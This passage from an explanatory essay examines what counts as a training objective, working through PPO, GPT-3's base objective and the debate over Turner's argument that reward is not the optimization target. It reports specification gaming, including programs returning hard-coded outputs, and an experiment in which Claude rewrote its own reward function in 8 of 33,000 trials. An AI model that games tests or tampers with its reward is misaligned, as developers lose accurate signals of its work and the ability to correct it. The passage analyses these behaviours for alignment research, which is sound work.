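Lowering the clipping limit changes the surrogate but not the target, so the policy takes smaller steps but still ends up near 0.25. Changing the penalty on the second move changes the target, and the policy ends up near the new best value. Expected return therefore passes a test that the error rate fails in the classifier. This is because PPO computes its advantages from the rewards, so changing the rewards changes the surrogate, whereas log loss doesn't take into account how bad a missed case is.

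Expected return can also change without affecting training. Suppose the first move has a third option, a hidden button worth 100 points, which the starting policy presses once in a billion games. The best policy is then to always press the button. If the designers lower the button's value to zero, the best policy is again to continue with a probability of 0.25. But in a run of a million games, there is about a 99.9% chance that the policy never presses the button, and then the program computes the same numbers whether the button is worth 100 points or zero. Training depends on the rewards the policy has received, which may not be enough to identify the policy with the highest expected return.

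As with the classifier, goals that the developers haven't included in the reward don't affect the updates. If they decide that the policy should also be fun to play against but don't change the reward, training stays the same.

### Awkward verdicts for the loss and the target

It seems better to define the objective as the function whose gradient the updates follow than as the number the program computes, because adding 5 to every example's loss changes that number without changing any update. However, this function may not appear in the code, as with GRPO's arcsine of the pass rate. With discounted rewards there may be no such function, so under this definition some training runs have no objective.

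One odd result of treating the target as the objective is that identical runs can have different objectives. This happens if two clinics run the same program on the same data, with the same updates, but one wants few errors and the other wants few missed cases. A defender can accept this, as people who base function on intentions do. It is harder to accept that the first clinic could change the objective of last year's training by changing its mind today, so the defender has to say that only the target at the time of training counts.

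It can also be hard to say what the target is. Expected return is only part of what researchers who develop reinforcement learning algorithms want. They also want a method that reaches high reward with little data and computation and works on other tasks, so a hand-written program that beats an Atari game would not satisfy them.

### Different quantities for different questions

The clipped objective, with its limit of 0.2, explains why PPO moved $p$ from 0.10 to 0.12 and no further in the first batch. Explaining why programmers clip the ratio at all requires expected return, because the unclipped surrogate is highest for a policy that loses a point in every game. Whether the project succeeded depends on what its owners wanted from the game.

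On this view, the answers do not compete. A fire inspector may say that a faulty heater caused a fire, while a chemist explains it by the presence of oxygen, and both can be right. The view also accounts for both intervention tests. When the clinic changed its target, the updates were not affected, so the target cannot explain them, but the change did affect which version of the network the clinic used.

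Treating each quantity as the answer to a legitimate question is a reasonable way to avoid many arguments, but sometimes people need a single answer. Suppose a contract requires a supplier to train a network "until the objective stops improving". For the 110-layer network that Guo and colleagues tracked, the stopping point would depend on whether the supplier used test log loss or test error. Accepting both as legitimate wouldn't settle which one to use.

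Some questions also can't be answered using any of the three quantities, such as why only one of the two classifiers of cows and camels fails on cows standing on sand. Explaining that requires looking at the failing classifier's weights.

### Turner's four usages of "loss"

The objection to the word "objective" comes mainly from research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who publishes as TurnTrout, distinguishes four things people mean when they talk about a loss function:

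- the physical computation that a machine carries out during training
- the mathematical function that this computation implements
- something that represents a goal, as in "a loss function aligned with writing good novels"
- something that a trained system wants to keep low

A program's physical computation can differ from the mathematical function it implements, even in simple cases. If a program rounds a probability of 0.9999 to the nearest 16-bit number, it gets exactly 1 and computes a log loss of zero, whereas the mathematical loss is about 0.0001 and has a nonzero slope. Careful programmers avoid most such errors, but "the loss that the program computes" is still ambiguous because it can refer to either the physical computation or the mathematical function.

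Turner would keep the first two usages and drop the third. He asks what one should expect to observe if someone claims that a loss is perfectly aligned with writing good novels. The claim might mean that a system can get a low loss only by actually writing a good novel. It might mean that, in some idealized version of the problem, the loss is lowest for text of the kind found in good novels. Or it might mean that training on the loss produces a model that people can easily prompt to write good novels. A loss could satisfy one of these claims without satisfying the others. For example, next-token loss on a library of great novels comes close to satisfying the second, but a model could get a low loss on that text without writing anything.

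Turner's criticism applies to a common way of dividing up the alignment problem. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger describes "outer alignment" as aligning the loss function with human goals, and "inner alignment" as aligning the model's learned objective with the loss function. Turner says he doesn't know what he would find in a model's weights if someone had achieved both. He would rather say how a developer wants the model to think and act, and why training on a given loss should produce such a model.

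It may still be useful to say that a loss represents a goal, if this means that behavior the designer dislikes always gets a higher loss than some better behavior available to the model. Gradient descent will then tend to correct bad behavior that occurs during training. By this test, the log loss on the cow photographs represents the goal of recognizing cows, but only in pictures like those in the training set. Training includes no picture of a cow on sand, so the loss doesn't penalize a mistake about one.

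The fourth usage is also ambiguous. A system that "wants to minimize its loss" might try to keep the loss value stored in memory low, or it might try to make accurate predictions. Editing the memory would achieve the first goal but not the second. Turner quotes the researcher Leo Gao, who makes the same point about reward. A system could raise its reward by doing what its designers intended, rewriting the reward function, changing the stored number or making a transistor misfire. Gao argues that a system embedded in the world has no uniquely defined reward to care about and can only care about facts about the world.

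### What was GPT-3's base objective?

Turner's article refers readers to the question of what exactly the base objective was for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. In alignment research, the base objective is the criterion by which training selects one model over another. GPT-3's developers trained it to predict the next token, but that description leaves open which text the prediction is about.

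Suppose the training text ends in 2019, and a user enters "In 2023, the British prime minister was". The best answer is "Rishi Sunak" if the objective is to predict the correct continuation, but the best guess might be "Boris Johnson" if the objective is to predict typical internet text from 2019. A model that gives Sunak a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6 nats when scored on the correct continuation, but could be close to optimal at predicting 2019 text.

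A more exact answer is that GPT-3's objective was to predict text drawn at random from its training data, with each source weighted as the developers chose. An even stricter definition includes only the passages used in training, in the proportions in which they were used. This describes the updates most closely, but the objective then doesn't cover prompts from outside the data, so one can't say that GPT-3 did badly on such a prompt by the standard of its own training. One can only ask what loss it would have received if the prompt and a particular continuation had been in the data.

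That makes it hard to define a misaligned model as one that pursues something other than its base objective. If the base objective applies only to the training data, two models that predict these data equally well also meet the objective equally well, however differently they behave elsewhere. One response is to ask instead what kind of model the developers wanted and why they expected training to produce it. Another is to accept the ambiguity and call a model misaligned only if it fails under every reasonable interpretation of the objective. The second response keeps the familiar terms, but people still have to agree on which interpretations are reasonable.

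### Is reward a target by definition?

Turner had made a similar argument about reinforcement learning in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Textbooks describe the field as learning to maximize reward, and he thinks many people infer from this that a sufficiently capable system will seek reward for its own sake. He calls a system a "reward optimizer" if it would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. His argument covers policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO.

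Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The button press makes the computations that led to this action more likely to recur. If these computations concerned trash, the robot becomes better at dealing with trash. It may later learn that the button exists, but nothing in its training has made it more likely to act to get the button pressed. On this account, reward shapes the policy but does not have to describe what the finished policy pursues.

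One objection is that training selects policies with high reward. Turner replies that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If a system is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce people who care about fitness above all else. He also points out that theorems guaranteeing a reward-maximizing policy require a system to explore in ways no real system could survive, and the hidden button shows the same limit on a smaller scale.

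In the comments on the essay, Paul Christiano doubts that policies would learn to pursue only the task. He expects gradient descent to favor policies that pursue reward over time, since a policy that understands the world well will tend to earn more by choosing actions because they lead to reward than by trying to complete the task. He thinks policies would learn the task instead of the reward only if the two coincided perfectly in practice. He also considers the comparison with people weak evidence, because human brains do much more than search for high reward.

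Steve Byrnes replies that reward and task completion may be closely correlated in a system's early experience, so the system might come to want the task, the reward or both. If it already wants the task and understands its situation, he argues, it may not go on to explore everything that would earn reward. But where Turner claims that systems *will not* try to maximize reward, Byrnes would say only that they *will not necessarily* do so. Lukas Finnveden objects that with human feedback, doing the task always differs slightly from pleasing the rater, so a system can nearly always earn slightly more reward by working out what the rater will approve. Byrnes answers that other influences, such as regularization, could outweigh a slight advantage.

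A KL-penalized reward could favor either doing the task or predicting what raters will approve. Suppose a policy that always does the task properly earns an average reward of 0.99, and one that predicts raters' approval earns 1.00. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.04$, the second policy scores higher overall only if its KL divergence from the starting model exceeds the first's by less than 0.25 nats. The disagreement is therefore partly about quantities that people could measure for a particular system, such as how often the task and the reward differ, how much reward a policy gains by exploiting the difference, and how much further it must move from the starting model to do so.

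In a later review of his essay, Turner separates reward optimization from "specification gaming", in which a system finds an unintended way to satisfy the tests, as the programs that returned hard-coded outputs did. He thinks nearly all observed "reward hacking" is specification gaming and doesn't contradict his claim. As evidence, he cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude gradually towards changing its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

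The experiment gives only limited support, because a system can choose its actions for the sake of reward without tampering with the reward function. Turner acknowledges that nobody knows how to test reliably for such a motive. He also withdraws an argument from 2022, which assumed that systems would have no concept of reward early in training. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could reinforce thoughts about it. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

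His claim about definitions does not depend on that prediction. Whether PPO, the training algorithm, tends to increase expected return is a separate question from whether the finished policy seeks reward. An intervention test can separate them. If developers delete the reward model after PPO training, the policy's responses stay the same, because the policy no longer uses it. If they delete it from a system that uses Best-of-N sampling, the system can no longer choose between responses. That system maximizes reward as it runs, even if nobody used reward to train the weights.

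A policy gradient method can also produce a network that responds to reward after training, when its weights are fixed. Suppose a network repeatedly chooses between two levers. One pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and there is a 2% chance that they swap before each round. If the network's input includes its past rewards, the best policy is to keep using one lever until it is probably the worse one. After a long series of wins, the probability that the lever is now worse is 11% after one loss, 35% after two in a row and 67% after three, so the network should switch after the third loss. Reward can therefore guide a trained policy, but the network may be using past rewards only as evidence about the levers, so it need not be a reward optimizer in Turner's sense.

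*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) also questions whether a reward function states what training should achieve, but for a different reason. It finds that a proxy reward must meet demanding conditions to be safe to optimize, and suggests that learned reward functions may be better viewed as "auxiliaries to policy learning" than as specifications. The paper notes that its conservative definitions weaken this conclusion.

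Giving up the word "objective" would also have drawbacks. In optimization, calling a quantity the objective does not imply that anybody wants it. Turner himself keeps the mathematical loss because there are proven results about it in learning theory. In the two-move game, $p$ ends up near 0.25 with either clipping limit because expected return is highest there and the policy tries both actions often enough for its updates to reflect this. Saying only that reward reinforces some actions does not explain that result.
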